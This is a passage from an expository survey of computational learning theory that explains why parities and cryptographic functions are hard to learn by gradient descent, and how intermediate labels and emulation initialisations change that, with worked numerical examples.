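The gradient distinguishes the correct pair from the others. Suppose one intermediate label is x₁x₄. Multiplying it by x₁ and x₄ gives +1 on every example, while multiplying it by any other pair gives random signs whose average over m examples has magnitude about 1/√m. The transformer's attention weights determine how much each earlier position contributes to the next result, and gradient descent raises the two weights for the correct pair.

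Kim and Suzuki proved that one gradient step is enough to learn a parity if the number of examples is somewhat larger than n². This requires teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own. The guarantee holds even if an adversary adds a small error to the gradient. However, the architecture already contains part of the solution. A fixed function turns the average of two signs into their product, and attention depends only on the positions of the inputs, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

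For comparison, they proved a lower bound for training on final answers alone. If the parity involves a constant fraction of the bits and the sample is exponentially large, no method that uses a polynomial number of slightly inaccurate gradients can learn it. With a polynomial sample, different parities are no longer exactly uncorrelated on the data, so the bound is much weaker. For example, with somewhat more than n¹¹ examples, it only rules out success within a small power of n steps. The proven advantage of intermediate labels is therefore modest for polynomial samples, though the advantage in the experiments was large.

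Those experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with parities on 8, 16 or 32 of them, and compared four versions of training. For the 32-bit parity, the results after 350 passes were:

- With only the final answer as a label, the network learned nothing and its output stayed near zero.
- With intermediate labels but no teacher forcing, it learned some of the early steps. Its mistakes then spoiled the later ones, and the final answer never improved.
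- With teacher forcing, it learned the parity.
- With a consistency check in place of teacher forcing, it also learned the parity.

The consistency check blocks later steps until the earlier ones give informative results, so the network learns the chain one level at a time. Kim and Suzuki proved that with this check, learning can take as few as log₂ k training steps, which is five for k = 32. The second version in the list shows that intermediate labels don't help much if errors in the early steps can spread.

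Several later papers extend these results. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that a transformer can represent the step-by-step computation of any parity on up to half the bits. For the parity of all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with a chain of thought than without one. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the order of the steps can differ between examples. Noisy parities remain learnable in this setting, and transformers trained on noiseless examples behaved similarly.

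A stronger comparison covers all efficient algorithms, not only those that use gradients. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) considers a rule that generates random bits one at a time, each with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits. The learner has to predict the probability that the final bit is 1. It can learn this in polynomial time if it sees complete chains, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do so in general from the final bits alone, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. Each step in this model is random, so intermediate labels can help even when they aren't exact.

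### Removing the steps again

Kim and Suzuki's trained model still has to write out the chain for every answer. Two papers from 2026 show that training can remove this requirement. In *Learning through Internalization*, a simplified one-layer transformer first learns to produce all the running parities. Training then drops them one at a time from the beginning of the chain, so at each stage the model must start with a parity of one more bit, until it gives the complete answer in a single step.

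*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is a constant fraction of n. Training removes the intermediate steps over log₂ k stages, each with a batch of somewhat more than n² examples. After the last stage, the error on new strings is smaller than any inverse power of n. The paper also shows that without intermediate supervision, gradient methods with polynomially many examples and queries can't do noticeably better than chance.

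The finished network therefore computes, without any visible steps, a parity that training on final answers alone can't find. Suitable weights existed from the start, and the intermediate labels let training find them. But writing those labels required knowing the secret subset. This doesn't settle whether ordinary data could help training find a cryptographic key in the same way, without anyone intending it.

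## Starting weights that make SGD run any learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that, from suitable starting weights, SGD on one example at a time can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. Designing these weights requires no knowledge of the target, whereas intermediate labels help training by putting part of the answer into the data.

### The universality theorem

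Suppose an algorithm learns a randomly drawn yes-or-no function of n bits to accuracy α, using polynomially many labelled examples and polynomial time. Then there is a polynomial-size network that SGD trains, in polynomially many steps, to an accuracy that approaches α as n grows. This holds for any distribution over the inputs and any distribution over the functions. A program can build the network and its starting weights in polynomial time without knowing which function was drawn. The only change to the data is that each input has two extra random bits.

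An emulation initialisation is a set of starting weights that makes SGD's updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm. The network performs only as well as the algorithm it emulates, so it still cannot learn functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Abbe and Sandon show that one network can cover every learning algorithm, so the designer doesn't have to choose which one to emulate. The designer needs only an upper bound nᶜ on the number of examples required and on the time per example. The network emulates a program that lists every algorithm up to log log n bits long, trains each on nᶜ examples, tests them on nᶜ more, and keeps the most accurate. This works for large enough n, but the n required can be extremely large. At n = 1,000,000 the list contains only programs of up to four bits, and it doesn't include a 1,000-bit program until n reaches 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

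### A circuit that SGD can't damage

An algorithm that takes examples one at a time repeatedly reads an example and its memory, then computes what the memory should contain next. A network can do this computation with a built-in circuit and store the memory in some of its weights. But SGD normally changes every weight that affects the loss, so it would damage the circuit and write unwanted values into the memory.

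Abbe and Sandon prevent this with an unusual activation function. A unit outputs the cube of its weighted sum when the sum lies between −1 and 1. The output is constant at 2 when the sum is above 3/2 and at −2 when it is below −3/2, and a smooth curve joins the pieces. On the constant parts, a small change in a unit's incoming weights doesn't change its output, so the gradient for those weights is exactly zero.

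The circuit represents 0 as −2 and 1 as 2. An AND unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, so its sum is 2 if both inputs represent 1, and −2 or −6 otherwise. An OR unit adds 2 instead, and a NOT unit multiplies its input by −1. All these sums have absolute value at least 2, so every unit in the circuit stays on a constant part of its activation function, and SGD never changes its incoming weights.

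Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from that weight to the network's output, and the circuit can block either one by making the input to a unit on that path exactly zero. The activation function is cubic near zero, so its derivative at zero is zero and no gradient passes through a blocked path. If the circuit opens a path and the network's output is wrong, SGD changes the weights on that path. The step size makes the update subtract exactly twice each weight, which turns w into −w and flips the stored bit. The path has an even number of weights, so its contribution to the output stays the same.

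If the output is right, however, the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and SGD changes no weights. If the network stored only the examples it got wrong, it would learn from a biased sample. To avoid this, the circuit uses one of the extra random bits as a guess at the label during the learning phase. It prepares to store the example with the guessed label, and the network outputs the opposite of the guess. SGD then stores the example if the guess is right, because the output is wrong, and changes nothing otherwise. Every example therefore has the same 50% chance of being stored, always with its correct label, and training needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

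### Gaussian elimination, carried out by SGD

For parities, the memory has room for n labelled strings, which takes n(n + 1) bits, plus a few bits to count them. At n = 100, this is about 10,100 bits. When a new string arrives, the circuit checks whether it is a sum, mod 2, of strings in memory. If so, the network outputs the sum of their labels. If not, it tries to store the new string.

Suppose the secret subset is again {1, 3, 4}:

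1. The string 1100 arrives with label 1. The memory is empty and the random guess is 1, so the network outputs 0. This is wrong, and SGD stores 1100 with label 1.
2. The string 0111 arrives with label 0. The guess is 1, so the network outputs 0, which is right. Nothing changes.
3. The string 0111 happens to arrive again. This time the guess is 0, the output is 1, and SGD stores 0111 with label 0.
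4. The string 1011 arrives. It is the sum of the two stored strings, so the network outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct.

After about 2n examples, the memory usually contains enough strings to express every other string as a sum. From then on the network is always right, so its weights stop changing. The network stores a table of examples in its weights, not the secret subset itself, and its circuit solves the equations again for each new input.

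For parities, the network can output 0 instead of a random guess for every string that it can't yet express, and so store only strings with label 1. Those strings generate all the others for any parity of at least one bit.

Abbe and Sandon cite a 2016 theorem by Raz that a parity learner needs memory of order n², or else exponentially many examples. A memory of about n² bits is therefore not wasteful, even though the secret subset takes only n bits to write down. The proof is wasteful in using at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, whatever the value of n. It needs so many because the contributions of all the open memory paths must add up to exactly 1 or −1, and each contribution is tiny because the path's signal passes through several cubes. This is still "polynomial size", because the number doesn't grow with n. An activation function that raised small inputs to the power 11/9 instead of cubing them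 would reduce the minimum to around 1,000.

### How much noise the construction tolerates

In a second version, Abbe and Sandon allow an error in every weight at every step. The network still learns if each error is at most 1/(n²t), where t is the number of examples. With n = 100 and t = 110, this limit is about one millionth.

The noisy version can't reuse memory units, because errors would build up with each flip. It has a separate unit for every combination of training step, input position and bit value, and writes to each at most once. The activation function is flat over a short interval around zero, so that a path stays blocked when its sum is slightly off.

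In this version the network makes no guesses during learning and always outputs about ½, while the labels are +1 and −1. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the output is then −1 for a positive label and 3 for a negative one. With the right step size, a positive label changes the stored weight from w to w + w = 2w, and a negative label changes it to w − 3w = −2w. The doubled size records that the unit has been used, and the sign records the label.

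The tolerated noise shrinks only polynomially as n grows, whereas exponentially small noise can stop full-gradient training from learning parities. But the proof assumes inputs of more than about 10²³ bits. Abbe and Sandon describe their choices as unreasonable in many ways, because nobody uses such an activation function and the step size is so large that training keeps overshooting the minimum. They sketch a version with smaller steps but don't prove that it works. In that version, the memory weights start at a maximum of the loss, and a slight push sends each one towards its final value.

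### What averaging does to the memory

Now suppose each step uses the average gradient over all 2ⁿ strings. Consider a memory unit meant to record that the bit at position i was 1. Half of all strings have a 1 there, and the other half leave the unit alone. If the hidden parity involves at least two bits, half of the strings with a 1 at position i have a positive label and half a negative one. The average change to the weight is therefore

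½ × (½ × w + ½ × (−3w)) = −w/2

so the weight goes from w to w/2, whichever parity is the target. The update records nothing about the secret subset.

A batch of b examples mixes fewer strings. Each example changes the weight by w/b, by −3w/b, or not at all, so the total still depends on the individual examples. Whether the network can use this depends on how precisely it can measure the total.

### Batch size against precision

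In 2021 Abbe, Sandon and colleagues worked out how precise the gradients have to be. In their model, each step takes the gradients on b fresh examples, clips every entry to between −1 and 1, averages them, and rounds each average to a multiple of ρ. The rounding can be off by up to ¾ρ, and the guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the direction of rounding.

They found two thresholds:

- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can match any algorithm that learns from examples.
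- If b is large compared with log(n)/ρ², SGD with polynomially many weights and steps can do no more than a statistical query learner.

The answer is unknown between the two thresholds. At any batch size, SGD with suitable starting weights can do at least as much as a statistical query learner, provided its gradients are precise to within a constant fraction of the learner's tolerance.

The second threshold comes from sampling error, which is around 1/√b. If ρ is much larger than this, rounding removes the error, and a statistical query learner could then reproduce the entire training run with one query per weight per step. The threshold includes a logarithm because rounding has to remove the error for every weight at every step.

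The first threshold comes from counting. Suppose a query returns 1 for each example that has some property and 0 for the others. The average over a batch of b examples is then a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is below 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact number of examples with the property.

### Getting one example out of a batch

Exact counts make it possible to recover a single example, even though each step uses a new batch and earlier batches are no longer available. Abbe and colleagues write each example as one string, with the label first, and build up a prefix of that string over successive steps. At each step, they count how many examples in the batch start with the current prefix and, for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there.

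- If no example matches, they try again with the next batch.
- If exactly one matches, the counts spell out the rest of it.
- If several match, they lengthen the prefix by one bit, choosing 0 or 1 at random in proportion to how many matching examples have each.

In an example with batches of four, the secret subset is {1, 3, 4}. The first batch contains 1100 and 0110 with label 1, and 0111 and 1010 with label 0. The prefix is empty, so all four examples match it. Two have each label, so a fair coin chooses between the labels, and the prefix becomes "label 0". The next batch contains 1001 with label 0, and 1100, 0110 and 1000 with label 1. Only one example matches the prefix. For positions one to four, the fractions of the batch with label 0 and a 1 at that position are ¼, 0, 0 and ¼, so the matching example must be 1001. An error of up to ⅛ in each fraction would not change this result.

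For uniformly random strings, a prefix of only about log₂ b bits is enough to make a single match likely. The recovered example has the same distribution as an ordinary random example, so any learning algorithm can use it.

The remaining problem is to make a gradient answer such a query. Let q₁(x), q₂(x) and so on be the properties to count, and let the model output

1 − w₁q₁(x) − w₂q₂(x) − …

with all these weights starting at zero. The output is then 1 for every input. With labels of 0 and 1, only examples with label 0 contribute to the loss. After one step of size 1 on half the squared error, each weight wⱼ equals the fraction of the batch that has label 0 and property j. The next step uses a similar model with output 0 to count examples with label 1. A circuit protected from SGD reads the stored answers and sets up the next query.

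For parities on 100 bits, the proof guarantees 110 examples with 99% probability after about 22 million steps. This bound is loose, but it is still far below the roughly 10³⁰ examples that an honest statistical query learner needs.

Abbe and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent on a fixed training set of m examples can also match any learner that uses m examples, if ρ is below 1/(8m). The memory fails only when gradients are averaged over the whole distribution, or when rounding hides the contribution of a single example.

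### Coarse and fine rounding

The table lists the thresholds for two rounding steps at n = 100. The last column uses the natural logarithm and a value of 1 for an unspecified constant, so it gives only a rough scale.

| Rounding step ρ | SGD can match any learner for batches below | SGD can do no more than statistical queries for batches well above |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) | 32 | about 300,000 |
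| 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001) | about 1 million | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |

These numbers are only illustrative. The model rounds every gradient entry to a multiple of the same ρ, while computers usually store numbers in floating-point formats, whose rounding error is proportional to the size of the number. A small gradient entry therefore keeps more detail than the table assumes, though adding many numbers can lose some of it.

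Even so, the table suggests that batch size and rounding don't explain the failures of ordinary training. Barak and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With fine rounding, all those batches are far below the first threshold. With coarse rounding, batches of 32 or more fall in the range where the answer is unknown, and none comes near the second threshold. So at these batch sizes, precision alone doesn't limit SGD to what statistical queries can learn. Whether SGD can learn more than that depends largely on the network and its starting weights.

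Abbe and colleagues don't believe that real deep learning resembles their construction, which needs what they call "an extremely particular initialization". In the noise-tolerant network of 2020, each memory unit has one starting weight of 128 and another of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ in size. Weights drawn independently from a common distribution would be very unlikely to form that pattern throughout a network, but other, less conspicuous patterns might also work. Abbe and colleagues suggest looking for restrictions on the starting weights that rule out emulation but still allow what deep learning does in practice. They mention a 2021 result by Malach and others that just requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero can significantly change what gradient descent can learn.

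### Adding noise to the starting weights

Abbe and Sandon also proved a negative result for SGD on single examples. It allows any starting weights, but adds Gaussian noise to every weight before training and again at each step. Let the network have |E| weights, let γ be the step size and T the number of steps, and let B be a limit on the first three derivatives of the loss. Let p be the probability that training comes close to weights where a derivative exceeds B. For a random parity on n bits, the accuracy is at most

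½ + 2p + T · (360|E|⁴B²γ²/(πn) + 7(e/4)^(n/4))

when the starting noise has a standard deviation of about 16|E|γB/n. The noise added at each step is much smaller when γ is small.

If training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/γ, the term with γ² shrinks as the steps get smaller. Informally, with tiny steps the weights barely move while SGD goes through many examples, so the sum of the updates is close to a population gradient. A little noise then hides the remaining effect of individual examples.

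The bound is informative only when the steps are very small. Take n = 1,000, |E| = 10,000, B = 1, T = 1/γ and p = 0. The bound then guarantees accuracy below 51% only if γ is less than about 10⁻¹⁷, which means more than 10¹⁷ steps. The required noise is also tiny, with a standard deviation of around 10⁻¹⁵ at the start. At an ordinary step size such as 0.001, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't limit the accuracy.

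The theorem can also fail to apply when a network has large derivatives, since these act like a larger step size. Abbe and Sandon note that their noise-tolerant network learns parities with a constant step size, polynomial B and noise that shrinks only polynomially, so no version of the theorem could cover every combination of these quantities. The theorem shows that emulation fails when training is slow and noisy enough, but it doesn't settle what ordinary SGD does from ordinary random weights.

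### Is a pretrained network more like a random start or an emulator?

Much training today is fine-tuning, which continues training a network that has already learned from other data, such as a language model trained to predict text. The pretrained weights were fixed before anyone drew the hidden parity, so the theorems that allow any starting weights still apply, and noisy training on huge batches will fail. But the symmetry arguments for random starts no longer work, because pretrained weights don't treat all input positions alike. For small batches, none of the theorems above rules out success.

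A language model has rough versions of both parts of an emulator. SGD can store examples in its weights, since training can make it memorise passages, and the model can carry out many-step calculations on text it is given. To emulate Gaussian elimination, it would have to store about n labelled strings exactly, preferably after seeing each only once or twice, and then combine them correctly to label a new string. It isn't obvious why training a network to predict ordinary text would produce such exact storage.

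One could distinguish the two possibilities by fine-tuning the same model on parities of two, three, four and more bits and measuring how quickly the number of examples needed rises. A network that emulates Gaussian elimination needs about 2n examples, however many bits the parity involves. For a randomly initialized network, the number of SGD steps is conjectured to grow as n^(k−1) for a k-bit parity with k ≥ 2.

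In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training*, a transformer fine-tuned on a parity of three bits out of eight learned much more slowly than an emulator would. Without a curriculum, the model had only spurious success with 250,000 samples, and it learned the essential pattern in a run with 11 million. There are only 256 strings of eight bits and 56 possible three-bit subsets, and an emulator would need about 16 examples. With a curriculum, the model identified the right positions from few samples.

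*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* supports the same conclusion. On its sequence of three-bit parities, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked answers, did no better than chance when the number of samples was proportional to the input length. Adding standard reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, didn't help, but gradually hiding more of a worked solution did. The paper explains the failure with the conjecture for random starts, treating each parity in the sequence as a separate problem. Both experiments use very small parities, so they are weak evidence of what a large pretrained model could do with a long one.

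Two theoretical papers also study parities in this setting. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives an intuitive argument, but no proof, that a reasonable architecture, such as a transformer that predicts one token at a time, needs exponentially many training steps to form a parity feature, and that a pretrained transformer faces the same limit. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning on parities for a transformer that builds up its answer by multiplying pairs of earlier results. The architecture includes a squaring function suited to such products, and training has to find which results to combine, which is very different from storing examples and solving equations.

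### Solving a parity without changing the weights

A pretrained network can also work out a parity from examples in its input. TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained to predict missing labels in tables, reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without updating its weights. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tested it on the parity of all the input bits, for inputs of three to ten bits. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings with their labels, it predicted the parity with more than 99% accuracy. With 127 examples at each length, its accuracy rose from seven bits to nine and began to fall at ten.

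So pretraining can produce a network that infers a small parity from examples it has never seen. But Gaussian elimination would need only about 20 examples for ten bits, and the test doesn't show that the method extends to 30 or 100 bits. Nor does it show that SGD could use this ability, because the network received all the examples in its input at once, whereas an emulator has to keep them in its weights between updates.

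A language model with a list of labelled strings in its prompt might do better still. It could recognise a system of linear equations and solve it in writing, or write and run a short program for Gaussian elimination. Its success would depend on the mathematics it learned in pretraining, and would not contradict any lower bound on gradient descent.

A model can also learn from its context and from weight updates together, if the context contains helpful material during training. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves a statistical query lower bound for learning a certain task without this material. Like the other statistical query bounds, this bound doesn't by itself cover small batches with precise gradients.

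A test of learning by weight updates therefore has to keep the labelled examples out of the prompt when the model is tested on new strings. It also matters whether the model may write out intermediate steps, because it could then recall memorised examples and solve the equations in writing. The updates would have stored the examples, but the written reasoning would have computed the solution. That would be a form of emulation, even though no one had designed the starting weights for it.

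## Cryptographic functions: hard for every efficient learner

Cryptographic functions are hard for every efficient algorithm, whereas parities with correct labels are hard only for methods that learn from averages. Even SGD with an emulation initialisation therefore can't learn cryptographic functions. Abbe and colleagues point out that if gradient descent always found the best weights, it could learn every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. That is impossible if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output.

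### A function built from a short key

The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* opens with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined such functions precisely in 1984 and showed how to build them. Their construction uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a random string of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. To evaluate the function, one runs the generator on the secret key and keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. One then repeats this step on the remaining half with the second input bit, and so on through the last input bit. The output is the first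 bit of the final string. A 128-bit key thus fixes the labels of all 2¹²⁸ inputs of 128 bits, and anyone with the key can compute any label with 128 runs of the generator.

Such generators exist if any one-way function does, as Servedio (2025) notes in the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

### Why a successful learner would break the function

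Valiant noticed in 1984, in the paper that founded this branch of learning theory, that pseudorandom functions must be hard to learn. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, write out the proof. Suppose that an efficient learner uses m random examples and then predicts the label of a new random input with probability 1 − ε. Someone has a black box that contains either a pseudorandom function with a random key or a completely random function, and wants to know which. The learner provides a test:

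1. Ask the box for the labels of m random inputs, and train the learner on them.
2. Ask for the label of one more random input, and compare it with the learner's prediction.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if the prediction is right.

If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the prediction is right with probability 1 − ε. If it contains a random function, the new label is a coin flip that has nothing to do with the earlier ones, unless the new input happens to repeat one of the m examples. Let α be the probability of such a repeat. The prediction is then right with probability at most ½ + α/2, so the test tells the two cases apart with an advantage of at least

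½ − ε − α/2

For random inputs of 128 bits and a billion examples, α is below 10⁻²⁹, so a learner with 51% accuracy gives an advantage of almost exactly 0.01. Checking its predictions on 100,000 new inputs reduces the sampling error to about 0.16 percentage points, which makes the test nearly always correct. But by definition no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, so no efficient learner can reach this accuracy.

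The proof uses the learner only as a black box, so it makes no assumption about architecture, batch size or precision. It covers SGD on single examples as well as Gaussian elimination. The test of Blanc and colleagues may also contain fixed information prepared in advance. If the function is secure against such tests, then no starting weights of polynomial size help, including pretrained ones, however much work went into finding them, as long as they don't depend on the key.

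Choosing its own inputs doesn't help the learner either. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that after the learner has queried a random function on polynomially many inputs, the function's value on a new input is still independent of whatever the learner has concluded.

These functions are hard to learn only if there are many possible inputs. If only a thousand different strings occur, a network can memorise their labels, and α is close to 1, which makes the bound useless. Blanc and colleagues show that pseudorandom functions remain hard on any set of inputs whose size grows faster than every polynomial, when the learner receives random members of that set.

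### What the proof assumes

Kearns's theorem about parities and statistical queries needs no unproven assumption, but proving that functions are hard for every efficient learner does. P = NP would mean, roughly, that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody has ruled this out, and Servedio notes that if it is true, polynomial-size circuits are efficiently learnable.

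A partial converse is that learning would be easy on average without one-way functions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes an argument for this that treats a set of labelled examples as the output of a generator. The generator picks a random function f with a short description and m random inputs, then outputs x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. Once m exceeds the length of the description, this output is longer than the random bits used to produce it. If no pseudorandom generators exist, some efficient method must predict one of the output's bits from the earlier ones slightly better than chance. When the inputs are uniform, their bits are unpredictable, so the predictable bit must be a label. The method is therefore a learner, since it predicts a label from earlier labelled examples and a new input.

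*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that each typical kind of circuit either contains pseudorandom functions or is learnable, but not both. The theorem allows learners and attackers that take nearly exponential time, so a kind of circuit without pseudorandom functions may still be impractical to learn.

### Learning to decrypt

Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption to give a second argument from cryptography that some functions are hard to learn. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages of her choice to produce as many labelled examples of the decryption function as she likes, each a ciphertext paired with its message. If that function were efficiently learnable, she could learn to read other people's messages.

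One of their examples is a form of RSA. Encryption cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. With the primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and the message 2 becomes 8. Decryption takes the cube root modulo N, in this case by raising 8 to the power 27 modulo 55, which gives back 2. The key's owner computes the exponent 27 from the primes. Cryptographers believe that when the primes have many hundreds of digits, nobody can take such cube roots efficiently without knowing the primes.

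Raising a number to a large power takes a deep circuit, because it involves many multiplications in sequence. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by adding the repeated squares of the ciphertext to the input. For the ciphertext 8 these are 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36, which are its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers modulo 55. The decryption exponent is 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, so decryption only has to multiply all of them except 26, and a shallow circuit can do that. As with a parity, the secret is which subset to use. The added powers reveal nothing more about it, since anyone can compute them from the ciphertext.

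Later work found hard functions in smaller and smaller classes. Servedio traces this work through results by Naor and Reingold, Klivans and Sherstov, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, and Daniely and Vardi.

| Result | No efficient learner exists for | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Polynomial-size formulas | Cube roots modulo N are hard to compute |
| Naor and Reingold | Circuits with five layers of majority votes | Certain products of two primes are hard to factor |
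| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of nᶜ halfspaces, for any c above 0 | An unusually short vector in a high-dimensional lattice is hard to find, even approximately |
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz | Intersections of somewhat more than log n halfspaces | Random instances of a standard logic puzzle (k-SAT) are hard to refute |
| Daniely and Vardi | Intersections of any number of halfspaces that grows with n | Certain very simple pseudorandom generators are secure |

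These classes correspond to small neural networks. A majority vote is a unit that switches on when its weighted sum passes a threshold. A halfspace is the set of inputs that switch on one such unit, so an intersection of halfspaces is a network with one hidden layer whose output is on only if every hidden unit is on.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) uses generators that have a secret string and a public list of small groups of positions in that string. Each output bit is the same simple function applied to the secret bits in one group. If we treat each group as an input and its output bit as the label, an intersection of a few halfspaces computes every label, and the secret string determines the halfspaces' weights. An attacker trains the learner on some of these examples and measures its error on the rest. An error of at most 20% indicates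 that the bits came from the generator, since no hypothesis can do that well on random bits except by luck.

The results cover different input distributions. Naor and Reingold's functions are hard to learn on uniformly random inputs, even for a learner that can choose additional inputs. The results on halfspaces apply to learners that must work on any distribution, and the hard distribution in Daniely and Vardi's proof consists of encoded groups of positions, which need not resemble natural data.

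The assumptions can also turn out to be wrong. In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived hardness results from a new and rather strong assumption about random logic puzzles. An efficient algorithm soon refuted it, and later papers rederived the results from weaker assumptions.

### Parity with wrong labels

The two standard examples of noisy equations are learning parity with noise (LPN) and learning with errors (LWE). In the usual form of LPN, the learner must recover a secret string c from random strings z and labels c·z mod 2, where noise flips each label independently with a fixed probability (Peng, 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*).

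Here is an instance with four bits and one wrong label. The secret subset is {1, 3, 4}.

| String | Correct label | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 |

The learner sees only the first and last columns. It can check all sixteen subsets and find that {1, 3, 4} disagrees with one recorded label, while every other subset disagrees with at least two. The data therefore determine the answer, but this method takes 2ⁿ checks.

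Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method that adds examples together, as Gaussian elimination does, but uses far fewer in each sum. For example, when n = 100 and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the method can split each string into four blocks of 25 bits. It sorts the examples into groups that agree on the first block, then adds one example in each group to all the others. The sums are zero on the first block. Repeating this on the sums for the second and third blocks leaves strings that can be nonzero only on the last 25 bits, each the sum of eight original strings.

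The label of such a sum is correct with probability ½ + 1/512. At that accuracy, around five million sums are enough to test all 33 million settings of the last 25 secret bits and pick out the correct one. Each round of grouping uses at most 33 million examples, so a little over 100 million examples are enough. Trying every subset would require testing about 10³⁰ subsets.

More blocks would make the groups smaller, but each extra block doubles the number of labels in a sum and shrinks the sum's small advantage over a coin toss by squaring it. The best trade-off takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), where O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Servedio gives this as the best known running time for any constant noise rate below one half. It grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but much faster than any polynomial. At n = 1,000, the version described here would need more than 2¹⁴⁰ examples.

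Unlike a pseudorandom function, a noisy parity is easy to learn when the learner can choose its inputs. The learner queries the labels of a random string and of the same string with bit i flipped. The two correct labels differ exactly when bit i belongs to the subset. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the comparison is right 62.5% of the time, so a few hundred pairs are enough to determine whether each bit belongs.

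### Equations with small errors

LWE replaces bits by whole numbers modulo some larger number, and wrong labels by small numerical errors. Let the modulus be 17 and the secret be (4, 9, 2). The learner might see these equations, in which each right-hand side is off by at most 1:

- 5s₁ + s₂ + 12s₃ ≈ 3
- 8s₁ + 13s₂ + 3s₃ ≈ 2
- s₁ + 6s₂ + 10s₃ ≈ 9
- 16s₁ + 2s₂ + 7s₃ ≈ 12

The exact values are 2, 2, 10 and 11. Elimination fails because it multiplies equations, along with their errors, before subtracting them. To remove s₁ from the first equation, one subtracts five times the third. The errors in these two equations are +1 and −1, so the result is off by 6, and after another such step the error can be almost anything modulo 17. With three unknowns, one can try all 4,913 possible secrets, but cryptographic systems use hundreds of unknowns or more, which makes the search infeasible.

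LWE can't be used directly as a pseudorandom function because its errors are random, and a function must return the same value each time it is given the same input. *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) shows how to generate the errors deterministically. The resulting functions have very shallow circuits, and some need only a constant number of layers of threshold units, whatever the length of the input. If the underlying lattice problems are hard, networks of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute functions that no efficient training method can learn from examples.

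### Ciphers with too few rounds, and secrets with too many zeros

Networks have had some success against weakened cryptography. An early example is Gohr's *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019). Speck32/64 is a cipher that scrambles a block of data in 22 repeated rounds. Gohr encrypted pairs of plaintexts under random keys. In half the pairs, the two plaintexts differed by one fixed pattern of bits, and in the other half they were unrelated. Gohr trained a network on ten million pairs to distinguish the two kinds from their ciphertexts.

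The network was right 92.9% of the time after five rounds, 78.8% after six and 61.6% after seven. At eight rounds, it learned nothing from ordinary training and reached only 51.4% when trained in stages. The method works because a fixed difference between plaintexts still leaves a statistical trace after a few rounds, and each further round removes more of it. The network also never had to learn a key, since every pair used a new one.

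In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict the right-hand side of LWE equations from the coefficients, then worked out the secret from how the predictions changed with the input. They recovered secrets of up to 128 entries, all 0 or 1, with at most four ones. Only about 10.7 million secrets of that length have exactly four ones, so a simple search would also find them. A 2023 successor, *SALSA PICANTE*, reached 350 entries with up to 60 ones, far beyond simple search. It first processed the data with lattice reduction, a standard cryptanalytic technique that makes the coefficients smaller. Sparse secrets help because few coefficients contribute to each equation. Neither attack threatens the standard systems, whose secrets aren't sparse in this way.

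### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Programs for simulations and games use number generators that pass statistical tests but don't claim to be secure. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last by

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

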